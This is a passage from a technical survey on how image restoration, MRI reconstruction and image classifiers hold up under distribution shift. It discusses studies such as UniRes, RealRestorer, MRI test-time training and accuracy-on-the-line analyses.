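The LoViF images are sorted by kind of damage, but a photograph may be blurred, noisy and compressed all at once. Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *UniRes*, wanted to handle such mixtures without collecting examples of them. They took a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise in steps, and trained it on four separate tasks: super-resolution, motion deblurring, defocus deblurring and denoising. A short text prompt tells the model which task to perform. In use, the method runs several prompts at every step and mixes the resulting noise predictions:

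$$\tilde{\epsilon} = \sum_{k} w_k\, \epsilon(z_t, z_{\text{LQ}}, s_k), \qquad \sum_k w_k = 1$$

Here $z_t$ is the partly denoised image, $z_{\text{LQ}}$ the damaged photograph and $s_k$ the prompt for task $k$. A photograph with mostly motion blur should get a high weight for motion deblurring. The method tries up to 1,512 combinations of weights per photograph and keeps the one whose output scores highest on MUSIQ, a network that predicts how people would rate a picture's quality and needs no original for comparison.

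On 160 photographs with at least two kinds of damage, UniRes scored 68.2 on MUSIQ, an image-quality predictor, while the next best method, StableSR, scored 61.4. Part of that lead arose because UniRes searched for the weights that maximized MUSIQ. On two other quality predictors, it led the runner-up by only 1–2%. When a simple model predicted the weights instead, the MUSIQ score dropped to 61.9.

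Some of the training seems to carry over to mixtures. A version trained only on super-resolution, using images degraded by Real-ESRGAN's procedure, scored 47.8. The full model scored 53.5 when given only the super-resolution prompt, so training on the other tasks helped even when the prompt didn't mention them.

Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) compared artificial and real damage as training data more directly in *RealRestorer*. They trained an open-source model that edits images from written instructions to repair nine kinds of damage. Their artificial set has about 1.6 million pairs of damaged and clean images. Their real set has about 88,000 damaged photographs from the web. These had no clean originals, so image-generation models produced the clean versions. Automatic checks removed pairs whose content had changed, and people reviewed the rest.

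The test was a set of 464 damaged web photographs. A vision-language model rated the damage before and after restoration, and the improvement is the restoration score, RS. The final score is

$$\text{FS} = 0.2\,(1 - \text{LPIPS}) \times \text{RS}$$

where LPIPS measures how far the output departs from the damaged input. With artificial pairs alone, the final score peaked at 0.122 and then fell as training continued. Artificial pairs followed by a mix of 80% real and 20% artificial ones gave 0.146. Leaving the artificial pairs out of the second stage cost 0.004. Yang and colleagues give no score for training on real pairs alone, but they report that it deformed objects, shifted people's bodies and removed natural light sources.

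They attribute those faults to overfitting. The generated references could also be responsible, since a model trained on redrawn pictures may learn to redraw its inputs, and the experiment cannot separate the two causes. The vision-language model that rated the test outputs had also helped select the real training pairs, so training on those pairs may have raised the score for reasons unrelated to restoration. People's judgments agreed only loosely with the benchmark (rank correlation 0.30).

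Hu, Sahraee-Ardakan and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Manifold Distillation*, also make their own references, but for adapting an existing restoration network to a new source of damaged photographs:

1. The network restores the new photographs as well as it can.
2. A much larger text-to-image model converts each result into noise and regenerates it. Reusing internal signals from the first pass keeps the layout in place.
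3. An automatic quality score filters out poor results.
4. The network trains on the remaining pairs, mixed with its original training pairs.

The large model is needed only during this preparation, so the adapted network runs as fast as before. Hu and colleagues describe the second step as a projection onto the set of natural images, but an image in that set can still show something that was not in the scene. The filter in step 3 checks quality rather than correctness, and the original pairs in step 4 enforce accuracy only on the old kind of damage.

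### Detail that looks right and is wrong

Suppose a blurred digit in a house number is equally likely to be a 3 or an 8. As the first section explained, averaging the two minimizes the expected squared error but produces a smudge. A generative network may draw a crisp 8, which looks better but is wrong half the time. A quality predictor that has no original for comparison will score the 8 higher than the smudge even if the true digit is a 3.

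In Zhou and colleagues' tests on DRealSR, measures of fidelity and appearance rank the methods very differently. PSNR and LPIPS compare the output with the original, and MUSIQ rates the output by itself:

| Method | PSNR (higher is better) | LPIPS (lower is better) | MUSIQ (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| StableSR | 26.71 | 0.328 | 58.5 |
| DACLIP-IR | 26.45 | 0.418 | 41.0 |
| UniRes | 26.25 | 0.393 | 62.1 |
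| DiffBIR | 24.58 | 0.467 | 66.1 |
| SUPIR | 23.72 | 0.435 | 59.8 |

DiffBIR has the best appearance score, the worst LPIPS and the second-worst PSNR. UniRes includes a way to adjust this trade-off. One of the predictions it mixes starts from a copy of the photograph shrunk to a quarter of its width and enlarged again. The copy has lost detail, so the network invents more. Without this component, UniRes's MUSIQ score on the mixed-damage photographs falls from 68.2 to 62.8, so most of its lead over StableSR depends on replacing recorded detail with generated detail.

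Some loss of PSNR is acceptable in exchange for realism. For a given damaged image, let the possible originals have variance $V$ around their mean. A restorer that outputs the mean has an expected squared error of $V$. An ideal generative restorer picks one possible original at random, with the correct probabilities. Its output and the true original are independent draws from the same distribution, so its expected squared error is $2V$. This lowers PSNR by 3 dB, and any larger loss must have another cause.

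By that standard, the largest image-editing models can lose far too much. On Yang and colleagues' web photographs, OpenAI's GPT-Image-1.5 had the highest restoration score of the eight models tested, 1.58 compared with 1.31 for RealRestorer. On FoundIR photographs, which have originals to compare against, its PSNR was 12.9 dB, an error of about 58 brightness levels out of 255. RealRestorer's was 21.5 dB, though it had trained on FoundIR's rain pairs. Part of the 8.6 dB gap may come from small shifts or brightness changes across the whole picture, which PSNR penalizes as heavily as false detail.

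PSNR can also be higher for a model that changes very little. After restoration training, the PSNR of RealRestorer's base editing model fell from 22.8 dB to 20.4 dB on compressed FoundIR photographs, while its restoration score on compressed web photographs rose from 0.38 to 1.07. The training probably made the model remove more of the damage and also alter more of the picture.

Claims that a restoration network generalizes to real photographs therefore rest on two kinds of incomplete evidence. Tests that compare the output with an original can expose invented detail, but they cover mostly still scenes and a limited set of cameras, and the RealSR networks show that a network that succeeds on one set of cameras may not do well on another. Tests on web photographs cover far more kinds of damage, but a high score shows only that the output looks undamaged and, at best, resembles the input. Neither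 is enough for uses where a false detail does harm, such as reading a number plate or reconstructing a medical scan.

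## Medical images measured under other conditions

Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) allows a stricter test of restoration on real data than photography does, because the physics of the scanner determines the matrix $H$ and a slow, complete scan provides an original to compare with the restored image. The body part, the scanner and its settings can all change between training and use.

### Filling in a partial scan

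An MRI scanner records an image's spatial frequencies, which together are called k-space, instead of its pixels. The centre of k-space holds broad areas of light and dark, and the outer parts hold edges and fine detail. The scanner fills k-space line by line, which takes time, so an accelerated scan skips most of the lines. At fourfold acceleration, an image with 320 lines needs only 80.

The review by Heckel, Jacob and colleagues (2024), *Deep Learning for Accelerated and Robust MRI Reconstruction*, describes the scan with the same equation as a damaged photograph, $y = Hx + n$. For a scanner with several receiver coils, the measurement from coil $i$ is

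$$y_i = M F S_i x + n_i$$

Here $S_i$ is the coil's sensitivity at each point of the image $x$, $F$ is the Fourier transform, and $M$ keeps only the recorded lines. Many images fit the same partial measurements. Setting the missing lines to zero gives a poor one, often with aliasing, an artifact in which faint copies of the body part overlap.

Compressed sensing, the leading method before neural networks, looks for the image that minimizes

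$$\|Hx - y\|^2 + \lambda R(x)$$

The first term penalizes disagreement with the measurements. The second is small when a few wavelets (short wave-shaped patterns) can describe the image, which is true of most scans. Nothing in the formula is trained, but a developer has to choose $\lambda$, usually by trying values on example scans.

A U-Net, the standard baseline network, starts from the zero-filled image and learns to remove the artifacts. VarNet, a stronger network, alternates between the measurements and a learned correction:

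$$x_{t+1} = x_t - \eta_t H^{*}(Hx_t - y) + \text{CNN}_t(x_t)$$

The middle term, in which $H^{*}$ is the conjugate transpose of $H$, adjusts the image to fit the measurements better. The small network $\text{CNN}_t$ removes noise and artifacts.

A hospital's data can differ from the training data in several ways. Scanning brains instead of knees changes $x$, as does choosing a different contrast, the setting that determines which tissues look bright. A weaker magnet gives noisier measurements, which changes $n$. Using different coils or recording different lines changes $H$.

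### How much quality is lost

In *Measuring Robustness in Deep Learning Based Compressive Sensing*, Zalbagi Darestani, Chaudhari and Heckel (2021) compared two trained networks, U-Net and VarNet, with compressed sensing, which needs no training, and ConvDecoder, an untrained network fitted afresh to each scan. They started from fastMRI, a large public collection of complete knee and brain scans, and tested three changes at fourfold acceleration: knee scans from Stanford with thinner, noisier slices; brain scans for networks trained on knees, and the reverse; and the 100 fastMRI knee images that a fifth method had reconstructed worst.

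All four methods lost similar amounts of quality under every change, so the method that was better on familiar scans usually remained better. This is surprising for the untrained methods, which depend on the original data only through a few settings such as $\lambda$. In a later study, *Robustness of Deep Learning for Accelerated MRI*, Lin and Heckel (2024) found that using the wrong one of two values of $\lambda$ lowered the SSIM of compressed sensing (where 1 is a perfect match) by only 0.004 to 0.007, which suggests that those settings matter little. However, they changed the contrast and magnet instead of the body part, so the two results need not conflict.

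Some of the loss comes from harder images, which no training can fix. In *Test-Time Training Can Close the Natural Distribution Shift Performance Gap*, Zalbagi Darestani, Liu and Heckel (2022) separated this from the loss that training can fix by training a second network on the new kind of scan and testing both networks on that kind. On brain scans, a U-Net trained on brains scored 0.919 and one trained on knees scored 0.852. The 0.067 difference is the part of the loss that better training could recover. On the hardest fastMRI images, the corresponding difference was only 0.0004, so the drop there came almost entirely from their difficulty.

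VarNet was particularly sensitive to the coarser frequency resolution of the Stanford scans, but the results don't show this failure because Zalbagi Darestani and colleagues adjusted the data by hand before comparing the methods. A hospital that omitted this step would get worse images than the published scores suggest.

### The dispute over instability

The 2021 study was partly a response to *On instabilities of deep learning in image reconstruction* (Antun, Renna and colleagues, 2019), which tested six networks for MRI and computed tomography (CT) and concluded that deep learning typically gives unstable reconstructions. The tests covered tiny changes to the input, small added details, and more measurements than in training.

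To test tiny changes, an algorithm searched for a small alteration $r$ of the image that made $\|f(y + Hr) - f(y)\|$ large, where $f$ is the network. It found nearly invisible alterations that produced severe artifacts, some of which a doctor might mistake for anatomy. The same alterations did not affect compressed sensing.

But the algorithm had searched for the weaknesses of the networks, not those of compressed sensing. Genzel, Macdonald and März (2020), in *Solving Inverse Problems With Deep Neural Networks*, ran a similar search against total variation minimization, another classical method, and found that a U-Net was more robust. Zalbagi Darestani and colleagues then searched against each of their four methods separately, using ten knee images. Alterations designed for compressed sensing damaged its output badly and the U-Net's only mildly, while those designed for the U-Net did the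 reverse. The team declined to rank the methods, because the search may come closer to the worst case for one method than for another.

Some sensitivity is unavoidable for any method that recovers fine detail. Suppose two images $x$ and $x'$ differ by a small lesion, and a method $f$ reconstructs both correctly from noiseless measurements. Then

$$\frac{\|f(Hx) - f(Hx')\|}{\|Hx - Hx'\|} = \frac{\|x - x'\|}{\|H(x - x')\|}$$

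If only 1% of the lesion's energy falls on the recorded lines of a single-coil scan, the right-hand side is 10. To avoid missing the lesion, the method must therefore amplify the resulting change in the measurements tenfold, even when noise causes the same change.

The results of Antun and colleagues fit this trade-off, since networks that were very stable in one of the first two parts of the test tended to be very unstable in the other. Deep MRI, a network trained on heart scans, was highly sensitive to tiny alterations but clearly reproduced letters and card symbols added to the image. Theoretical work in *Deep neural networks can stably solve high-dimensional, noisy, non-linear inverse problems* (2022) also fits the trade-off. The paper notes strong evidence that networks cannot stably reach high accuracy when there is very little noise, but shows that they can be robust relative to the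 noise when there is a lot of it.

The claim about small details is harder to judge. The network that lost the added symbols entirely had trained only on pictures of ellipses, so any real scan was far from its training data. In 22 fastMRI knee images with annotated abnormalities, Zalbagi Darestani and colleagues found that VarNet reproduced the abnormal regions most accurately and compressed sensing least accurately. But they also cite a fastMRI competition in which every network failed to reproduce a meniscus tear in one knee scan. A network that is accurate on average can still omit something serious in one patient's scan.

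The claim that extra measurements can make reconstructions worse has held up best. Antun and colleagues found that three of the five networks they could test this way got worse when given more k-space or CT data than in training. Lin and Heckel's results for U-Nets on knee scans show the same effect. A network trained at fourfold acceleration scored 0.903 at fourfold and 0.899 at threefold, although a threefold scan contains more data. One trained at sixteenfold fell from 0.828 to 0.758. Training on a mixture of twofold, fourfold, eightfold and sixteenfold scans prevented most of this loss. The resulting network scored 0.912 at threefold, which it had not trained on, and at each of the four accelerations in the mixture it came within 0.001 of the network trained only on that acceleration.

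Given this dispute, stability alone is not a good reason to prefer compressed sensing. It is also unclear how often harmful artifacts occur in practice, since the noise in a real scanner is not chosen to be the worst possible. Antun and colleagues allow that large statistical tests might show such artifacts to be rare.

### Training on more kinds of scan

Lin and Heckel combined 13 sets of scans with about 413,000 slices in total. They covered brains, knees and prostates, four scanner manufacturers and magnets from 0.3 to 7 tesla. For comparison, they trained the same networks on fastMRI knees alone and fastMRI brains alone. The table gives VarNet's LPIPS scores (lower is better). The last four rows are datasets left out of the combined training set, and the last column is for a VarNet trained on the kind of scan in the test:

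| Test scans | fastMRI knees | fastMRI brains | 13 datasets | Same kind as test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fastMRI knees | 0.209 | 0.246 | 0.210 | 0.209 |
| fastMRI brains | 0.226 | 0.206 | 0.206 | 0.206 |
| CC-359, side view of brains | 0.306 | 0.251 | 0.173 | 0.161 |
| Stanford 2D, various body parts | 0.244 | 0.241 | 0.228 | 0.226 |
| NYU knees | 0.201 | 0.223 | 0.198 | 0.193 |
| M4Raw GRE, brains at 0.3 tesla | 0.344 | 0.273 | 0.269 | 0.219 |

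The combined training barely reduced performance on the fastMRI scans and improved it on all four new datasets, but by very different amounts. It closed 87% of the gap between the better of the two fastMRI networks and the last column on CC-359 and Stanford 2D, about 38% on the NYU knees and only 7% on M4Raw GRE. CC-359 is also a rather easy test, because the training data included the same collection of head scans sliced in two other directions. Diverse training data is clearly worthwhile, but these results are weak evidence that one network would work on any scanner.

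In the deraining experiments, by contrast, more varied backgrounds made networks worse at removing unfamiliar rain. The two results are compatible, because variety seems to help when it covers what changes between training and testing. The deraining networks were trained on a narrow range of rain and tested on different rain. The medical imaging network received a new random choice of recorded lines at every training step, and its test mainly changed the content and scanner.

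Scans of patients with a disease can also be a distribution shift if the training scans are all healthy. Lin and Heckel trained reconstruction networks on 4,500 fastMRI brain images without abnormalities, and others on the same images plus 2,500 with abnormalities. Within the abnormal regions, both versions reconstructed the images equally well on average, even when the abnormality covered 1% of the image or less. Lin and Heckel suggest that the networks learn small local patterns, which abnormal tissue shares with the rest of the brain. This result is reassuring for reconstruction, but it does not test whether a diagnostic network can recognize the disease, which is covered in "Studies of deployed systems".

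Training for too long can undo some of the robustness. A U-Net trained on one contrast of brain scans improved on both brains and knees for about 15 passes through the data. After that, it kept improving slightly on brains but got clearly worse on knees. A developer who tested only on brains would have kept training. Fine-tuning the broadly trained network on one new dataset also improved results on that dataset but worsened them on the others.

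### Adapting the network to each scan

Even a partial scan contains information about how it differs from the training data. Test-time training uses that information to adjust the network before it produces the final image. The version in Zalbagi Darestani and colleagues' 2022 study works as follows:

1. During ordinary training, add a second loss, $\|y - Hf(y)\|_1 / \|y\|_1$, which measures whether the output image would have produced the recorded measurements.
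2. For each new scan, set aside some of those measurements and adjust the network's weights to reduce the second loss on the rest. This requires no original image.
3. Stop when the error on the measurements set aside begins to rise, because further adjustment would fit the partial data at the expense of the image.

They tested four changes: from knees to brains, from fastMRI to Stanford knees, from one brain contrast to another, and from fourfold to twofold acceleration. "Target" is the kind of scan in the test and "source" the kind in the original training. The scores are SSIM:

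| Shift | U-Net: target | Source | Source, adapted | VarNet: target | Source | Source, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Body part | 0.9187 | 0.8521 | 0.9225 | 0.9344 | 0.8717 | 0.9315 |
| Dataset | 0.7164 | 0.6830 | 0.7226 | 0.7442 | 0.7062 | 0.7247 |
| Contrast | 0.9026 | 0.8506 | 0.9067 | 0.9105 | 0.8744 | 0.9084 |
| Acceleration | 0.9004 | 0.8385 | 0.9176 | 0.9224 | 0.8744 | 0.9203 |

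With adaptation, the U-Net did better on all four shifts than a U-Net trained on the target scans in the ordinary way, and VarNet came close to its target-trained counterpart on three. On the Stanford knees, adaptation recovered only about half of VarNet's loss relative to a VarNet trained on the target scans in the ordinary way. The published figure is higher, at 87% of the gap, because it applies adaptation to the target-trained VarNet as well, which lowered that network's score from 0.7442 to 0.7295.

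The second loss has to be part of the original training. Without it, adapting the network to each scan lowered the score in six of the eight cases, by as much as 0.10. Existing networks would therefore need retraining before a hospital could adapt them this way.

A simple example shows why the method can work. Suppose the signal lies in only $k$ of the $D$ possible directions, training has found those directions, and $P$ is the projection onto them. The restorer outputs $aPy$, and the noise variance in use, $N$, is unknown. Zalbagi Darestani and colleagues choose $a$ to minimize

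$$\|y - aPy\|^2 + \frac{2ak}{D-k}\,\|y - Py\|^2$$

The second term measures $y$ in the directions that contain only noise, so it gives $N$. When $k$ and $D - k$ are large and the signal has variance 1, the best value is $a = 1/(1+N)$, the ideal multiplier from the theory section. The adaptive rule there failed when the signal's variance doubled, because it counted the extra signal as noise. Here, a signal variance of 2 and a noise variance of 0.01 give $a = 2/2.01$, which is still correct. But if the new signal extends into other directions, the method counts that part as noise. Zalbagi Darestani and colleagues therefore warn that different shifts may need different losses.

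The main practical obstacle is time. Adaptation took between 1.2 and 12.9 minutes per slice on one graphics processor. Adapting a U-Net from knees to brains took 10.1 minutes per slice, and fastMRI brain scans average about 16 slices, so adapting to every slice of one patient would take more than two and a half hours. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *D2SA*, reduce the repetition by adapting first to the patient, using what the slices have in common, and then to each slice. They report better images and faster convergence on four MRI shifts.

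Adapting a model only when necessary would save more time. *Unsupervised Detection of Distribution Shift in Inverse Problems using Diffusion Models* (2025) proposes a way to measure the shift from partial scans alone. It estimates the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the image distributions learned by two diffusion models, for example one trained on brains and one on knees or prostates. It tests the estimate at fourfold to eightfold acceleration by comparing it with the value from clean images. It also uses 64 partial measurements to adapt a mismatched model and reduce the divergence. However, a large divergence would not show how much diagnostic detail the reconstruction had lost.

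### Public images that are already processed

All these experiments deleted lines from complete raw scans. Researchers without raw data sometimes start from finished images in a public database, compute k-space from them and delete lines from that. Shimron, Tamir and colleagues (2022) called the resulting errors "implicit data crimes", because the researchers may not know that earlier processing has made the task easier.

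Suppose a scanner recorded 160 lines, and its software added 160 lines of zeros around them to give a smoother, larger picture. A researcher computes k-space from that picture and keeps 80 of its 320 lines, mostly near the centre, for a nominal acceleration of four. If 60 of those 80 lines are among the 160 real ones, the true acceleration is 160/60, or about 2.7. Most of the missing lines contain zeros, which a network can easily learn to predict. In a real fourfold scan, the network would receive 40 of the 160 lines and do worse.

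JPEG compression causes a similar problem by discarding fine detail from the image later used as the original, so the network scores well without recovering that detail. A held-out test set from the same database cannot expose either problem. The shift appears only when the network receives raw measurements from a scanner.

### When another program reads the image

A reconstruction is often the input to another program, such as one that outlines an organ, so errors in the reconstruction can cause a distribution shift for that program. Han, Li and colleagues (2026) studied this in *The Lift Spectrum* with a single-pixel camera. The experiment is not medical, but it also involves inferring an image from a few coded measurements. The camera projects 512 patterns onto a scene and records one brightness value for each, and these values are used to reconstruct an image of 128 × 128 pixels.

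To outline the main object, one system reconstructed the image and then applied a second network trained on such reconstructions. Another network produced the outline directly from the 512 values. When the measurements had no noise, the best system with a reconstruction step was more accurate than the direct network, but with noise it was less accurate.

At a signal-to-noise ratio of 20 dB, the relative disturbance in the reconstructed image was 20 to 70 times that in the measurements. The outlining network had learned from clean reconstructions, so the shift in its inputs was far larger than the noise level alone would suggest. The same reversal appeared on a real optical bench, in what Han and colleagues describe as a proof of concept. For medical scans, the comparison suggests testing the reconstruction network together with the program that reads its images, at the noise levels expected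 in use, because a reconstruction network that scores well on its own can still produce images unlike those the second program was trained on.

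## Does accuracy on familiar data predict accuracy on new data?

In the MRI experiments, the reconstruction method that was better on familiar scans was usually better on new ones too, but four methods are too few to establish a rule. For classifiers, researchers have run hundreds of models on an original test set and one collected later or elsewhere, then plotted each model's accuracy on the new set against its accuracy on the original. If the points form a narrow rising band, a developer can use accuracy on the original set to pick the best model for the new data, without labelling any of the new data.

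### A second test set for ImageNet

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tested whether years of tuning on the same test photographs had inflated classifiers' scores. They repeated the original collection procedure as closely as they could to build ImageNetV2, with ten new photographs for each of the 1,000 classes. The classifiers of the time were 11 to 14 percentage points less accurate on the new photographs, but their ranking hardly changed. Each point gained on the old test set came with slightly more than one point on the new one. If developers had only fitted their models to the old photographs, the latest gains would have been smaller on the new ones.

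The scores are now dated, and part of the drop is an artifact of how the new photographs were chosen. Recht and colleagues asked several annotators whether each photograph fitted its label, then chose new photographs with the same rate of agreement as the old ones. With few annotators, the measured rate depends partly on chance. The candidates came from a pool with lower agreement on average, so a high rate for a new photograph often overstated how well it fitted its label. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, estimated that correcting for this leaves about 3.6 of the 11.7 points unexplained.

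### The line and effective robustness

The points lie closest to a straight line after a change of scale:

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{OOD}}) \approx a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{ID}}) + b$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. It stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, so a rise from 98% to 99% becomes a larger change than a rise from 50% to 51%.

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) used such a line in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* to correct for a model's starting point. They define the effective robustness of a model $f$ as

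$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_{\text{OOD}}(f) - \beta(\text{acc}_{\text{ID}}(f))$$

where $\beta$ gives the accuracy on shifted data that a line fitted to ordinary models predicts. Take an invented line with $a = 1$ and $b = -0.4$, and three models:

| Model | Familiar data | Predicted on shifted data | Actual | Absolute drop | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 55% | 39% | 39% | 16 points | 0 |
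| B | 90% | 81% | 81% | 9 points | 0 |
| C | 76% | 62% | 70% | 6 points | 8 points |

Model B's accuracy drops much less than model A's, but the line predicts this difference from B's higher accuracy on familiar data. Model C does 8 points better than the line predicts, so something about its design or training probably helps with the shift. Model B is still the better choice for the shifted data because its accuracy there is 81%, compared with 70% for model C. Effective robustness is therefore useful for finding promising training methods, while accuracy on shifted data is useful for choosing a model.

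Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. Models that resisted artificial damage, such as that in ImageNet-C, mostly had little or no effective robustness on natural shifts such as ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet. The main exception was training on larger and more varied data, which helped on several natural shifts but closed only a small part of the gap. (CLIP later landed far above the line, for reasons that "Experiments that change the training data" examines.)

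Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2021) disagreed in part. In *The Many Faces of Robustness*, they found that training on artificially altered images improved accuracy on ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, toys and other renditions of ImageNet objects, but that no method they tried helped consistently on every natural shift. Training on altered images probably makes a classifier less dependent on texture, which helps it recognize a dog in a painting but does little to help it recognize one seen from an unusual angle. When Dünkel and colleagues succeeded by fine-tuning on generated pictures, they were also testing on drawings and similar renditions.

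*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2021) is a collection of ten datasets whose distribution shifts arise in real applications. The datasets include tissue slides from different hospitals, wildlife photographs from different camera traps, and satellite images from different years and regions. On Camelyon17, the tissue dataset, networks trained with standard methods detected tumours with 93.2% accuracy at hospitals included in the training data and 70.3% at a new hospital.

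*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) tested the line on several of these datasets. It held for the satellite images, the camera traps and many variants of ImageNet and CIFAR-10, across model designs, training-set sizes and lengths of training. The pattern is much more regular than domain adaptation theory would suggest, since the bound of Ben-David and colleagues allows models with equal accuracy on familiar data to differ widely on new data. The line was weaker for some artificial image corruptions and for Camelyon17.

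Mania and Sra offer one explanation. They argue that the examples in many benchmarks are about as likely to occur in the familiar data as in the shifted data, and that a weaker model rarely gets right what a stronger one gets wrong. When both conditions hold, the stronger model is unlikely to be less accurate than the weaker one on the shifted data. Both conditions could fail under a harsher shift.

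### Better models that do worse

Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, looked for cases in the Camelyon17 dataset where accuracy on familiar data fails to predict accuracy on new data. They took ten pretrained networks that differed only in their random seed and retrained only the last layer of each for one to ten passes through the data. In most of the networks, more passes slightly raised accuracy on hospitals in the training data and lowered it on the new hospital.

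Accuracy on familiar data varied so little among these models that the pattern was sometimes hard to see. Teney and colleagues therefore also trained 24 copies of the last layer at once, with a penalty for relying on the same features. These copies covered a much wider range of accuracies, and the decline in accuracy on new data became obvious, alongside a rising band of weaker models. When Teney and colleagues plotted only the ordinary models trained for ten passes, combining all ten networks, the decline disappeared and the points formed a vertical line. Wenzel and colleagues had found the same kind of line in an earlier large study and reported no trade-off.

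Four of five other datasets showed an inverse pattern to some extent, with accuracy on shifted data falling as accuracy on familiar data rose. One was Waterbirds, a set of images of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. Stopping each training run there at its highest accuracy on familiar data gave lower accuracy on shifted data than stopping at another point would have. The same was true of the MRI network, which kept improving on brains after it had begun to get worse on knees.

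An invented example can reproduce both patterns. Each input has two features, and the correct answer is +1 or −1. In training, each feature equals the answer plus independent standard normal noise. A classifier adds the features with weights $\cos\theta$ and $\sin\theta$ and answers with the sign of the sum, so its accuracy on familiar data is $\Phi(\cos\theta + \sin\theta)$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. In new data, the first feature is unchanged, but the second becomes $c$ times the answer plus the same kind of noise, so accuracy is $\Phi(\cos\theta + c\sin\theta)$.

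| Reliance on second feature | Familiar data | Link half as strong ($c = 0.5$) | Link reversed ($c = -1$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None ($\theta = 0°$) | 84% | 84% | 84% |
| Some ($\theta = 20°$) | 90% | 87% | 72% |
| Equal ($\theta = 45°$) | 92% | 86% | 50% |

Among models that differ in how much they rely on the second feature, those that do better on familiar data do worse on shifted data when the link reverses. Models that differ in quality show the opposite pattern on the same shift. Suppose poor training adds noise to the sum of the classifier with $\theta = 20°$, enough to halve both values inside $\Phi$. Its accuracy falls from 90% to 74% on familiar data and from 72% to 62% after the reversal. Most studies mix networks of very different quality, so they will mainly find that accuracy on shifted data rises with accuracy on familiar data.

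### Memorized label errors

The second feature in this example is a spurious correlation, a pattern that predicts the answer in the training data but not in other data. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that when such correlations are present, mistakes in the training labels can produce a falling line, where models that are more accurate on familiar data are less accurate on new data.

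Large networks can reach 100% accuracy on their training data even when some labels are wrong. No property of the object explains a wrong label, so the network has to memorize it using nuisance features, which are details irrelevant to the task. This does limited harm on familiar data, because the nuisance features stay in their usual range and the network gives each one little weight. A distribution shift can push many of them out of that range at once, and their small effects then add up.

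Sanyal and colleagues prove this for a linear classifier. Suppose it uses $k$ nuisance features, each with a weight between $\tau$ and $M$ in size. The shift moves the features by random amounts with spread $\sigma$, and on a weighted average it pushes them against the classifier by at least $\gamma$. Let $C$ be the highest score that any input gets. If $C \le \tau\gamma k$, then for any input correctly classified as positive,

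$$\Pr[\text{error after the shift}] \ge 1 - e^{-\Gamma}, \qquad \Gamma = \frac{k\,(\tau\gamma - C/k)^2}{2\sigma^2 M^2}$$

For instance, when every weight is 0.1, $\gamma = 0.5$, $\sigma = 1$ and $C = 2$, the lower bound on the classifier's error rate on these inputs is 0 with 40 nuisance features, 57% with 60 and 99% with 100. A larger training set with the same rate of label errors contains more errors to memorize. In Sanyal and colleagues' linear simulations, adding such data kept raising accuracy on familiar inputs while lowering it on shifted ones.

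They also trained more than 400 networks on satellite images in which the region was correlated with the label. Among networks that had memorized noisy labels, higher accuracy on familiar data went with lower accuracy on shifted data. The relation was positive with clean labels, and weaker but still positive with noisy labels if early stopping or a smaller network prevented full memorization. The spurious correlation alone was therefore not enough to make the relation negative. The experiment used a noise probability of 0.5 per label, far higher than a carefully checked dataset would have. The result matters more for labels collected automatically from the web, and it gives a practical reason to stop training before a network fits every example.

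### Whether benchmarks contain the harmful shifts

Benchmarks rarely show such reversals. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue that most benchmarks leave out the shifts that would cause one. They derive conditions under which a shift exposes a model's reliance on spurious features, and show that accuracy on the line disappears when those conditions hold. An earlier workshop paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, describes the condition as a spurious correlation that reverses or becomes much less reliable in the new data. The table above has the same property. When the link is only half as strong, a model that uses the second feature still does slightly better than one that ignores it, so avoiding the shortcut does not improve the test score.

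Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) illustrates the danger with chest X-rays of collapsed lungs. Many patients in one dataset already had a chest tube, which doctors insert as treatment, and a model learned to look for the tube. At a second hospital that also X-rays patients after treatment, the model would still score well because the tube would still predict the diagnosis. It would fail on untreated patients, who need the diagnosis most.

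Salaudeen and colleagues checked popular datasets and found that most still show accuracy on the line. They call these benchmarks misspecified, which is fair if the purpose is to test reliance on shortcuts. But the line is useful evidence for a hospital that wants to know how a model will do at a similar hospital. Benchmarks designed around spurious correlations have problems too. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (2024) notes that published results often disagree, and compares 22 methods on eight of these benchmarks. It proposes that ordinary training should at least fail on such a benchmark, but finds that on some, including ImageNetBG, accuracy is not clearly lower for any one group of images.

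### Searching for examples that reverse the line

A harmful shift might also be present in a benchmark but hidden in the average. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, search for it with a procedure called OODSelect:

1. Train hundreds or thousands of varied models on the familiar data and measure each one's familiar accuracy.
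2. Record which shifted examples each model gets right.
3. Give every shifted example a weight $s_j$ between 0 and 1, and adjust the weights by gradient descent to minimize

$$\operatorname{corr}\left(\text{acc}_{\text{ID}},\, \text{acc}^{\,s}_{\text{OOD}}\right) + \lambda\left(S - \textstyle\sum_j s_j\right)^2$$

4. Test the chosen examples on models that played no part in choosing them.

The first term is the correlation across models between familiar accuracy and accuracy on the weighted examples. The second keeps the number of chosen examples close to a target $S$. These are some of the largest subsets with a clearly negative correlation:

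| Shifted data | All examples | Subset | Subset's correlation | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 0.85 | 50,000 of 71,433 | −0.83 | −0.87 |
| Online comments | 0.98 | 25,000 of 52,823 | −0.96 | −0.73 |
| Tissue slides, hospital 5 | 0.80 | 60,000 of 146,722 | −0.62 | 0.28 |
| Camera traps | 0.89 | 1,500 of 6,122 | −0.40 | −0.54 |

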